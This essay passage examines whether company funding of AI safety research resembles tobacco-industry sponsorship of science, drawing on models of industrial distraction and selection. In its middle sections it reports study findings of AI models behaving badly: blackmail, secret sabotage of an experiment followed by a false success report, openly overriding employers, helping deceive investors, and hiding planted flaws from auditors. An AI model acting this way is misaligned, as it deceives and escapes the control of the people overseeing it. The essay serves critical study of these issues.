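Other philanthropy may also come to depend on the industry's fortunes. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan, who reported the projection in September 2026, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood could investigate OpenAI with a foundation's money, but if Berger is right, more of the funding for such investigations will depend on the share prices of the companies being investigated.

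## Does the comparison with tobacco fail if the funded research is useful?

Some of the safety research that AI developers pay for clearly works. Anthropic, for example, added a fellow's method of blocking jailbreaks to its own safeguards. The comparison with tobacco can still apply to useful research. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), who made the comparison at length in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, objected to what research funding did for the companies that provided it. They granted that many tobacco-funded projects had advanced science and improved people's lives, and said the same of most research that large technology companies fund.

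### The Abdallas' argument

Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto when he wrote the paper with his brother Moustafa, a student at Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The brothers took four reasons for funding universities from the literature on tobacco: to look socially responsible, to gain a say in their decisions and events, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find receptive academics who might be useful later.

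They found technology companies doing something similar under each heading. Tobacco lawyers had shown jurors in a 1990 Mississippi trial a list of the universities that the council supported, and Google boasted of how many papers on responsible AI it had released. At NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a present or recent tie to a big technology company. (The exception was about finance, and featured the heads of AI at four large banks.)

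The brothers did not accuse the companies of planning this. Litigation had exposed the tobacco industry's intentions, but nobody had comparable documents from Google or Facebook. They thought that money influences research even if nobody intends it to, because scientists who need grants adapt to their funders. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who refused to take Google's money, made much the same point to a NeurIPS panel. She said that one person might manage to keep funding and findings separate, but when many take money from one source there will be "a communal shift towards work that is serving that funding institution", as reported in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*.

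The Abdallas also likened the Partnership on AI to the Council for Tobacco Research. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership in 2016 to study AI's influence on society and develop good practice. Universities and civil-liberties groups joined, but someone at the MIT Media Lab complained that nonprofits had no power in it. The human-rights group Access Now resigned because it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing the behaviour of big companies takes time.

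This comparison fits one use of the council, borrowing the reputation of respectable institutions. Otherwise it is rather loose, because the council mainly gave grants. The AI Safety Fund is closer to the council in form, though it pays for research on the hazards of its donors' own products.

The brothers' account of the council is also too simple. They wrote that lawyers usually controlled the funding and refused any proposal that acknowledged the danger of smoking. Lawyers did control the special projects, but not the ordinary grants, one of which paid for Gary Friedman's unwelcome study of smokers. A board of eminent scientists whose portfolio of grants suits the industry looks more like today's AI fellowships than a council run by lawyers would.

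### The 58 per cent

The paper's most quoted figure is that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". It comes from the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. The Abdallas listed the tenure-track research professors and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or social impact between January 2015 and April 2020.

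There were 49 such professors, 16 of whom disclosed too little about their funding for the brothers to classify them. Of the other 33, 19 (58 per cent) had received company money at some point in their careers. Those 19 are 39 per cent of all 49. A single award many years earlier was enough to count, so "are looking to" is too strong.

Among AI professors of every kind at the same universities, 48 of 83 had taken company money, which is also 58 per cent. The brothers reported this comparison themselves, and it suggests that companies were funding AI researchers in general, including ethicists. The funding is still a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the companies had singled out their potential critics.

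If PhD funding and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie. By the same broad definition, so did 84 per cent of all computer scientists with known histories in the four departments. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* gives 84 per cent as the share of computer science professors who receive industry funding, without mentioning that the figure covers only four elite departments and counts old internships.

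None of these counts measures the effect of funding on research. The Abdallas did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so the 58 per cent figure is not evidence that money changes research.

### Objections to the paper

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the paper. Mohamed Abdalla told The Register, in *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021), that every reviewer at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, gave it the lowest possible score. Two of the three reviewers at AIES, the conference that accepted it, gave it the highest. Google had sponsored FAccT in each of the three years the brothers checked, but that does not show why FAccT's reviewers disliked the paper. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that academics at a conference that rejected it had called it "conspiratorial".

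That seems unfair to two people who said they could not prove intent. A better objection is that they used tobacco to provoke. They wrote that they wanted to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco funding, because academics at early workshops had been defensive and had trusted peer review to protect them. This may get computer scientists to think about conflicts of interest. But people recoil from tobacco money largely because cigarettes kill and the companies lied about it, and we can't infer much about a grant from Google from either fact. The brothers conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of an algorithm are harder to trace than a smoker's death.

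Google told The Register that it had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and that several of its programmes gave unrestricted funding. The reply would answer a charge that Google dictated results, but the Abdallas had not made that charge.

The brothers were willing to accept industry money for some technical problems, but wanted people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent. AI safety research doesn't fit clearly into either category. Finding out why a model deceives its users is a technical problem, but it also involves studying the harm a company's product does.

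### Research on the sponsor's own hazard

AI safety grants mostly fund research on a hazard the sponsor itself creates, which most of the council's ordinary grants did not. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt the comparison. Relevance doesn't prove good faith, since the tobacco lawyers' special projects were relevant too. But the lawyers were looking for other explanations of the harm, while most AI safety researchers are trying to find the harm and reduce it.

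AI has more than one hazard, however, and a developer may prefer to fund work on some of them. *Brainrot* (2026) presents loss of skills and addiction as neglected risks, and suggests that companies favour problems where early progress is easy and builds trust in the product. The paper acknowledges that its list of causes rests heavily on the authors' own perception. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000.

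Bo and colleagues think that calls for proposals on technical topics discourage research on people before anyone has written a proposal. Their examples are OpenAI's former Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project is a government scheme, so companies can't be entirely responsible for the preference for technical work.

A deeper omission is the question of whether a company should build or release a model at all. A researcher who studies why a model resorts to blackmail, and how to stop it, assumes that someone will keep making such models. That is reasonable for a four-month project, but if nearly all funded researchers assume this, policymakers may hear a lot about repairing models and very little about doing without them. Still, a finding that models blackmail people is useful to anyone arguing for a delay, whatever the researcher assumed.

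### Developers who admit the risk

A company that volunteers the harm its product could do is not manufacturing doubt about it. Cigarette companies publicly denied for decades that they had a problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that fully aligning highly intelligent models is "still an unsolved problem" and that the company's auditing could not rule out situations in which Claude, its own model, would choose to take catastrophic action. The council's sponsors probably would not have published a sentence like that about cigarettes in 1965.

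However, a company can admit that its old product is dangerous and still have a strong interest in funding research on a new one. Few people still disputed the dangers of smoking in 2017, when Philip Morris International set up its research foundation. According to the University of Bath's *Big Tobacco big conflict of interest*, the company did so just after launching IQOS, a heated tobacco product.

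An industry can also accept that a risk exists and ask for more evidence before anyone regulates it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress against acting too soon on tobacco. The paper also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed ties to companies. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta.

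The undisclosed ties are a fair complaint. But the comparison of quotations proves less than it seems to, because people who honestly lack evidence also ask for it. The tobacco companies' request was dishonest because they privately took the evidence seriously. Casper and colleagues do not show that the AI authors privately believed anything other than what they wrote, and they warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

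### Results that embarrass the sponsor

Researchers often defend company money by pointing to their findings that are unwelcome to the funder. In The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016), one researcher asked whether a company seeking influence would have encouraged work that "calls them out on bad privacy practices". Anthropic's fellows could similarly point to their 2025 study of simulated companies, in which Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

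A follow-up is less awkward for the sponsor. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve models the role of research agent at a simulated AI company, on a project the agent had already objected to. Lynch did the work as an Anthropic fellow, with co-authors at Anthropic, the training programme MATS and the AI Security Institute. In the first case they describe, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so that the run changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this when the project's leader asked direct questions.

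Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, although several openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. The next case study opens with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helping the founder of a failing company hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000.

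Anthropic therefore paid for work that reports faults in its own models but leads with worse faults in its competitors' models. A sceptic will notice this, but Lynch and colleagues warn against reading their rates as a ranking, because they developed the sabotage scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They also published all 240 transcripts, giving readers much more information than Hans Selye gave his.

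Other funded work does not embarrass anyone in particular. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them Anthropic fellows, built 56 models with hidden flaws to test methods of alignment auditing, which means searching a model for bad tendencies. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering its users, being secretly loyal to a country or opposing AI regulation, and would not disclose it when asked. The team then used an automated investigator to look for the flaws. The investigator's best tools used other models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested.

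The investigator caught the flaw more easily in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made it harder still to catch. This doesn't make any product look bad, but it should be uncomfortable for any developer that relies on audits, as Anthropic does. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the investigator so that other people could test their own methods, but publishing them isn't evidence that any company has changed a release decision because of the work.

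Anthropic's fellows developed and released an interpretability method for drawing "attribution graphs", which partly reveal the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Outside researchers can trace these steps in supported models, alter internal values, and check whether the output changes as they expected. Anthropic understandably lists this among the programme's successes. The work does not embarrass the company, and Anthropic's critics can use it as freely as anyone else.

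Companies have funded research that produced inconvenient results, but how much this should reassure us depends on results that outsiders cannot see. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give the example of a paper by Facebook employees on an intervention that appeared to reduce hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on interventions that had failed or made things worse, so outsiders could not tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first that appeared to work.

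Anthropic does better on this test, at least in *Teaching Claude why*, which describes a remedy that barely worked. But it goes on to describe one that did work, and publishing a failure alongside a success does a company little harm.

### Access and repair

Some safety research can only happen inside a developer or with its help. To find out why Claude blackmailed people, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its own training process and retrained the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixtures of data. No university could have done this without the company's consent. But most of the outside work that Anthropic pays for doesn't depend on internal access. Its fellows generally work without it, and they have more need of money, computing time and advice.

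The Abdallas agreed that critical research on a company's systems is nearly impossible without the company's permission, so they thought the law should compel companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics. It seems odd for a company to cite outsiders' lack of access as a reason to fund them when it could give them access without funding them.

The strongest point on the developers' side is that they can act on what they learn. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), the host suggested that no socially responsible version of the tobacco industry was possible, whereas technology is here to stay. Abdalla agreed that the two industries were different and was willing to assume that Mark Zuckerberg meant well, but he worried that good intentions inside a company survive only where they also suit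 its profits.

The blackmail research is an example of the two coinciding. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of refusing temptations much like those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the company rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. It then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The company reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test.

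Tobacco-funded virology did nothing comparable for a smoker. But cigarette makers also sold remedies, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention filters as a partly effective fix whose benefits the industry exaggerated. An AI company could similarly use a perfect score on one test to exaggerate how safe a model is. Anthropic itself disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, but behaved badly in unfamiliar scenarios much more often than later models did. Anthropic tested its remedies on models pretrained before it published the original study, so their pretraining data couldn't have described the test, though the data for models trained since then may well do so.

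Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its simulated employers in 13 of 20 runs, yet it belongs to the generation of models that no longer blackmails anyone in the blackmail test. The two faults are different, and the model was open about overriding its employers, but a buyer who had heard only about the perfect blackmail score would be surprised. A nonprofit manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained that everyone defers to the labs' scientists even though the companies have a business reason to make their models look robust.

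The charge of distracting mitigation (promoting a fix beyond the evidence so that a product looks safer than it is) doesn't fit this case, because Anthropic published the limits of its fix along with the fix. Anthropic still benefits commercially, since a developer that has fixed its model's tendency to blackmail has one less reason to delay the next release. Releasing sooner is appropriate if the fix works generally, but it is dangerous if the fix covers only the cases that somebody thought to test.

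### The facts in dispute

Both sides can accept that the research is often good and still disagree about its effects, including whether it misleads people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues hold that companies can use "real, even important, research" to draw attention away from their own products. Safety studies draw attention to the product, so the worry must instead be that legislators who read them will conclude that the developers have the main dangers under control. Researchers could test this by asking legislators what they believe before and after reading the studies, but neither the Abdallas nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues did so for AI safety research.

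The sides also disagree about how projects and researchers are selected. Letting Anthropic's mentors propose the projects could be a sensible way to match beginners with feasible work. It could also unintentionally screen out people whose methods or questions don't suit the company. The published papers can't show whether this screening happens, but a record of the applicants and proposals that the company turned down might.

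Whether company money distorts the research agenda depends mainly on what researchers would have done otherwise. If the money enlarges the field, a fellow who studies blackmail takes nothing away from work on addiction or on whether to release a model. If it draws people away from those subjects, that work suffers even when the blackmail research is accurate, and a review of the blackmail papers wouldn't reveal the loss. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports that papers with big-tech funding attract more citations, so a shift in topics could spread well beyond the people who took the money.

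The disagreement about dependence is over whether a researcher can publish something truly damaging to a sponsor and still find funding, access to models and a job the following year. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that many academics care about the problem, but that whoever acts first is the most likely to be harmed, by losing funding. Refuting him would take an unflattering paper that the sponsor tried to prevent rather than welcomed, by an author who went on to have a career.

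## How can accurate research by honest scientists still serve its sponsor?

Philosophers of science have modelled two ways a company can benefit from accurate research that nobody distorted to please it. In industrial distraction, the company funds or promotes accurate research that draws attention away from its own part in a harm. In industrial selection, it biases a field by funding researchers whose existing methods suit its interests, without changing anyone's views.

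People who defend company funding usually say that the findings are true and that nobody interfered. Neither defence answers these two charges. But the sponsor in the models wants its product's faults to stay hidden, whereas an AI developer often wants to find them, so the models need some adjusting before they apply to AI safety.

### Explaining away

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) takes Coca-Cola as its main example. The company paid for research on exercise and obesity and publicised it widely. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, and the scientists who complained about the campaign did not say the research was bad. But someone who learns that inactivity contributes to obesity has a good reason to blame soft drinks a little less.

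Statisticians call this "explaining away". A man who is sneezing suspects that he has a cold. If he then hears that the pollen count is high, he should suspect a cold less, because pollen could also explain the sneezing. The pollen count is otherwise unrelated to whether he has a cold.

O'Connor and Freeborn give a numerical example of the soft-drinks case. A listener starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks cause obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does, and treats the two questions as independent. Their preprint (Freeborn and O'Connor 2024) gives the probability of seeing a rise in obesity in each situation. The table applies those probabilities to 1,000 imaginary cases.

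| Drinks are a cause | Inactivity is a cause | Cases | Chance of rising obesity | Cases with rising obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 240 | 0.9 | 216 |
| Yes | No | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| No | Yes | 160 | 0.8 | 128 |
| No | No | 240 | 0.1 | 24 |

Once the listener sees that obesity is rising, only the last column matters. It adds up to 656 cases, and drinks are a cause in 504 of them, so the listener's belief that drinks are a cause rises from 0.6 to 0.77. Then the listener reads the exercise research and accepts that inactivity is a cause, which leaves the 344 cases in the first and third rows. Drinks are a cause in 216 of these, so the belief falls to 0.63.

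Nobody has lied to the listener, and the listener has reasoned correctly. The rise in obesity was evidence against soft drinks, and the exercise research has cancelled most of it. In this model, the listener's belief can't fall below its starting value of 0.6 as long as soft drinks add to the risk for inactive people. So this kind of distraction can offset the evidence against a product, but it can't provide evidence that the product is harmless.

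The same thing can happen to beliefs about how strong a cause is. In another version of the example, the listener is fairly sure (0.8) that people drink a lot of sugar and equally sure that they are inactive. New research raises the estimated chance that inactivity alone produces a rise in obesity from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance with both causes present from 0.9 to 0.95. If the listener's overall estimate of how likely obesity is to rise stays the same, the estimated chance that sugar alone does so must fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The fall is that large because the listener thinks most populations have both habits, so sugar-only cases are rare and the estimate for them has to drop further to offset the two increases.

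These results depend on three conditions. The audience must already know about the harm, or at least not change its mind about it. The two causes must be independent. And the product must multiply the risk by less when the other cause is present, as in the table, where sugar multiplies the risk by eight for active people but barely raises it for inactive ones.

One objection is that a listener who reasons correctly from true research should end up better informed. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that companies supply far too much information about the rival cause and too little about their own, that they choose causes the public isn't yet thinking about, and that the press tends to exaggerate. This seems right, but it places the harm outside the model. Given what this listener knows, 0.63 is the correct belief. It is too low only compared with what the listener would believe if someone had studied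 and publicised soft drinks just as energetically. As with the tobacco council's grants, the bias is visible only when all the funded research is considered together.

Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher at the National Cancer Institute, established convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), the tobacco industry's research council supported his work because another cause of the disease was useful to the industry. O'Connor and Freeborn say that the council publicised the work, and that Hueper regularly appeared as an expert witness and blamed patients' lung disease on asbestos rather than smoking. Asbestos workers badly needed this research, and it would be hard to write a rule that stopped cigarette makers from exploiting it without also making it harder to do.

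### Publicising some of the results

A company can mislead people with true findings from research it didn't fund. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a group of scientists comparing an established treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. A group of policymakers, initially sceptical of the new treatment, hears from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that favours the old treatment and none of the others. In many runs, the scientists concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that the old one was.

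The propagandist relies on small studies because they often point the wrong way by chance. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55 per cent of the time. About a quarter of honest studies with ten patients will show it succeeding in fewer than half. With 100 patients the figure is about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is under 0.1 per cent. In the model, a propagandist who could afford only a few large studies misled nobody. Policymakers also did better when they listened to more of the scientists directly.

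AI developers choose which of their fellows' papers to promote, so they could promote only the flattering ones. They don't always do so, however. Anthropic publicized the blackmail study, which was unflattering.

### Filters and other remedies

Filter cigarettes are a case of what O'Connor and Freeborn call distracting mitigation, the promotion of a remedy beyond the evidence.

In their preprint's example, the probability of harm is 0.9 if people use the product without a remedy and 0.2 if they have one that works. A regulator who thinks the remedy has a 0.1 chance of working will put the probability of harm at 0.83 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the company's publicity raises that chance to 0.5 in the regulator's mind, the probability of harm falls to 0.55. A regulator who would step in above 0.6 then leaves the product alone.

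Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether the remedy works. If it does, the true risk is 0.2, and the publicity has moved the regulator in the right direction, though not far enough. If it doesn't, the true risk is still 0.9, and the regulator is much further from it than before. Usefulness therefore matters here, unlike in explaining away. Excellent exercise research will distract people from soft drinks at least as well as mediocre exercise research, but an excellent cigarette filter would have made smoking much safer, so it would not have been a distraction.

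A company can distract people with true claims about a remedy that only partly works. O'Connor and Freeborn conclude that distracting mitigation usually needs false claims, because a company with a working remedy would have no need of propaganda, but this gives too little weight to partial remedies. *Industrial Distraction* flatly denies that filters prevent the harms of smoking, whereas Bak-Coleman and colleagues, including O'Connor, count filters as partly effective. AI remedies seem more likely to be partly effective than useless. If a remedy lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.7, a company can truthfully say that it helps. But a listener who is half convinced that it lowers the risk to 0.2 will expect a risk of 0.55, which is too low, and one who is fully convinced will underestimate it badly.

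A false remedy protects a product even better when there is also a rival cause to blame. O'Connor and Freeborn model a case like that of a smoker who uses filter cigarettes and has also worked with asbestos. If he trusts the filter and gets ill anyway, he will naturally look for something else to blame. In the model, after the harm appears, belief that the product is responsible is 0.76 and belief in the rival cause is 0.54. If the audience then comes to trust the remedy, belief that the product is responsible falls to 0.63 and belief in the rival cause rises to 0.77.

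They say distractions can also include remedies that don't exist yet. Carbon capture may one day greatly reduce fossil-fuel emissions, but they still regard the oil industry's promotion of it as a harmful distraction, because its benefits are unclear and companies promote it cynically to influence policy. By that standard, an AI developer that cited future safety techniques as a reason not to slow down could be distracting the public even if the techniques eventually worked. This seems fair if the developer overstates the techniques' chances of working, but rather harsh if it gives honest odds.

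Accurate research on the side effects of regulation can also serve a sponsor. Oil interests in the United States have drawn attention to the birds and whales that wind power may harm, and some of the underlying biology is sound. The preprint gives an example in which a wind farm has a 0.8 chance of a climate benefit worth 1 and a 0.5 chance of harm to birds worth minus 1, for an expected value of 0.3. Raising the chance of harm to 0.9 lowers the expected value to minus 0.1. This negative result depends on giving the harm to birds as much weight as the climate benefit. In practice, a campaign like this has to exaggerate how much the side effect matters, as well as how likely it is. Studies of what AI regulation would cost could have the same effect, even if their findings are correct and worth knowing.

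### Which AI research could distract?

Explaining away mostly doesn't apply to research on faults in AI models, because such research offers the public no other culprit.

Accurate research on users can still benefit its sponsor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give examples from social media. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing misleading posts. If users' habits can account for polarisation on their own, evidence about those habits takes some of the blame off the algorithm. A developer could benefit in the same way by paying for research on why lonely people overuse chatbots, but none on how chatbots keep them talking.

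Misuse is different, because many of the harms that safety researchers worry about require both a criminal and a model that will help. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.9 when both are present and 0.1 otherwise, with the same starting beliefs of 0.6 for the model and 0.4 for the criminal. When the harm occurs, belief that the model was at fault rises to 0.86. Learning that criminals were trying raises it further, to 0.93. Research on criminals therefore makes the model look worse, at least to someone who understands that the criminals needed it. A company could still hope that the public would forget this, but it would be relying on bad reasoning, which O'Connor and Freeborn's model does not require.

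Critics of AI safety research more often complain that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. This complaint presumably rests on the limits of people's attention, since explaining away requires two causes of one harm, and these are two harms from one product. The evidence on attention is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. However, the experiment measured individual opinions, and a funding agency with a fixed budget may not be able to fund work on both.

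*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the complaint step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. A simpler explanation of the investment is that ChatGPT impressed people, and the resulting rush made others worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. This is a good reason to be wary of the general complaint, though a particular company may still prefer to fund work on the more distant risk.

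### The heart drugs

Industrial selection affects the researchers themselves. The standard example involves heart drugs that killed a great many people. In the 1970s cardiologists began to think that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats might prevent fatal heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs "may sometimes aggravate arrhythmia and thus threaten survival" and thought that most patients with irregular heartbeats needed no treatment. His group treated only patients at high risk and judged a drug by whether those patients lived.

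*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) contrasts him with Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for what patients care about. A study of heartbeats took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more. Reasonable cardiologists disagreed about which measure to use.

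Drug companies looking for academic partners approached Morganroth and Winkle. When the manufacturers held a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Morganroth explained how to analyse the heartbeat data. Cardiologists with other views attended but did not get to present them. Over the following years, suppression of irregular beats became the normal measure of success, even among researchers without company funding.

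Morganroth used the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, before the companies began supporting him, so he could honestly say that they had not changed his mind. Winkle changed his mind after noticing that the drugs might have deadly side effects. He began testing them much more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. They didn't need to attack him or suppress anything, because the researchers who still liked the drugs kept publishing prolifically and were soon writing the textbooks and sitting on FDA panels.

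In 1987 a large randomised trial began comparing death rates among patients on the drugs and patients on a placebo. Its organisers stopped the main part in April 1989. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) reports that after ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3 per cent). The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Doctors had been prescribing them widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of people. Cardiologists may since have become too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the trial's warning about one of the drugs to kinds of patients the trial had never enrolled.

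Holman and Bruner think that the companies biased the whole field without corrupting anyone. They point out that several company-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs. Leefmann, relying on a later and fuller history by Holman, gives a less innocent account. In it, Morganroth repeatedly used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion. Companies also published the same studies several times and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence. If this is right, selection was mixed with manipulation, and we can't tell from this history how much damage selection alone would have done.

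Leefmann also points out that the cigarette makers spent money to keep a question open, while the drug companies needed cardiologists to regard a disputed question as closed, which Leefmann calls manufactured certainty. Manufactured certainty seems the likelier danger in AI, because a developer about to release a model gains far more from a test that everyone agrees it has passed than from an endless scientific controversy over whether it is safe.

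### Holman and Bruner's model

In the historical cases, money may also have influenced what researchers believed, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it cannot. Its 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and leaving them untreated. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it, so the right choice is to leave them untreated.

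The researchers don't know this, and they don't all measure success the same way. The simulation gives each researcher a pair of success rates drawn from bell curves centred on 0.5 and 0.45. A researcher who counts heartbeats, for example, might record the drug as working 52 per cent of the time. The simulation then repeats the following steps.

1. Each researcher picks the option that looks better so far and tries it on a number of patients, normally between 50 and 100.
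2. All of them revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. A company pays for extra trials by every researcher whose method makes the drug look good enough. In the main runs, the threshold is a success rate 0.03 above the true one, or 0.48.
4. Once in every 50 rounds or so, a researcher chosen at random leaves and a newcomer takes the place. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.

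The company funds researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is. Because the threshold of 0.48 is below the 0.5 that untreated patients achieve, some of these researchers may still find that the drug does more harm than good. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.03, about three researchers in 20 will qualify. If everyone uses the same accurate method, nobody will qualify, and the company's money will have no effect.

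The last step causes much of the long-term damage. If all 20 researchers run 75 trials each, each will train about 5 per cent of newcomers. If a company funds 100 more trials for one of them, that researcher's share rises to about 11 per cent. A newcomer who copies the same method will also qualify for company funding, and together the two will train about a fifth of the next arrivals. Holman and Bruner borrowed this turnover rule from evolutionary biology, where the standard formula gives the chance that one variant eventually takes over a population. In this simplified case, a single method has about a 1 in 20 chance of taking over without the funding. An extra 20 trials a round raises that to about 1 in 5, and an extra 100 makes it more likely than not.

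In the simulations, more variety in methods made the group less likely to reach the right answer even with no company involved, because some methods favour the drug by chance. Company money lowered the chance of a right answer further, and more money lowered it more. The researchers were honest and updated their beliefs perfectly on the data they had, and the company never asked any of them to do anything differently.

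### Public money

Public funding, the usual answer to biased private funding, made the bias worse in Holman and Bruner's model. They added an agency, based on the US National Science Foundation, that gave grants to anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round.

In the model, researchers' productivity starts out evenly spread between 50 and 100 trials, so half of them would qualify for a public grant without the company's help. In these runs, the company gave its favourites 20 extra trials, so nine in ten of them, everyone who started above 55, could pass the agency's threshold. The agency had no preference for the drug, but because it rewarded productivity, it favoured the researchers the company had already chosen.

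When the agency ignored company-funded work, its grants helped the group reach the right answer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could ignore such work, since it would have to know which work was company-funded, and scientists' disclosures are unreliable.

Their more basic objection was that in Holman and Bruner's model the company knows from the start how favourable each researcher's method is, which no company could know. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, simulated a company that has to find out. The simulation has 100 scientists, who on average have a 55 per cent chance of confirming a true hypothesis that the company would like to see rejected. In each of 400 cycles the company decides whom to fund, sees what they report, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. It makes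 half its choices at random, because if it stuck with its early favourites, it would often fund people who had just got lucky.

The modelers had expected the company to do badly without inside knowledge, but it still disrupted the consensus. When the scientists' methods varied enough, the company could turn them towards the wrong conclusion. The model has no newcomers and no rewards for merit, so selective funding can evidently do harm without either.

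The paper also modeled a funder that chose scientists at random. When it was the only source of money, the scientists usually reached the truth. When the company was funding research as well, random funding slowed the company down. The company needed a more varied group of scientists before it could mislead them, and some runs never reached full agreement on the truth. The paper says that random funding "seems to effectively counteract" the bias, but this overstates the result, which was a delay. The paper also did not test merit-based grants, so it doesn't show directly that a lottery would do better. Both funders in the simulation could support as many scientists as they liked, which a public lottery competing with a rich industry could not do.

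### Questions with uninformative answers

All of these simulations reduce science to a single question with two possible answers. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl criticises them for this and for assuming choices that make sense in drug trials but not in many other fields. Schöppl's own model has 30 agents and nine pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. Three pieces tend to support it, three count against it, and three are uninformative on their own. The agents look for evidence and share what they find with their neighbours.

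In one version, a quarter of the agents were under industry influence and investigated the least informative questions first. Although they did honest work and reported it truthfully, the group became less accurate and more divided than a group without them, and a small difference remained after 100 steps. The agents spent time passing on uninformative results when they could have been passing on better ones. In a harsher version, the influenced agents shared only genuine findings that happened to point the wrong way, which roughly doubled the group's average error between steps 10 and 50.

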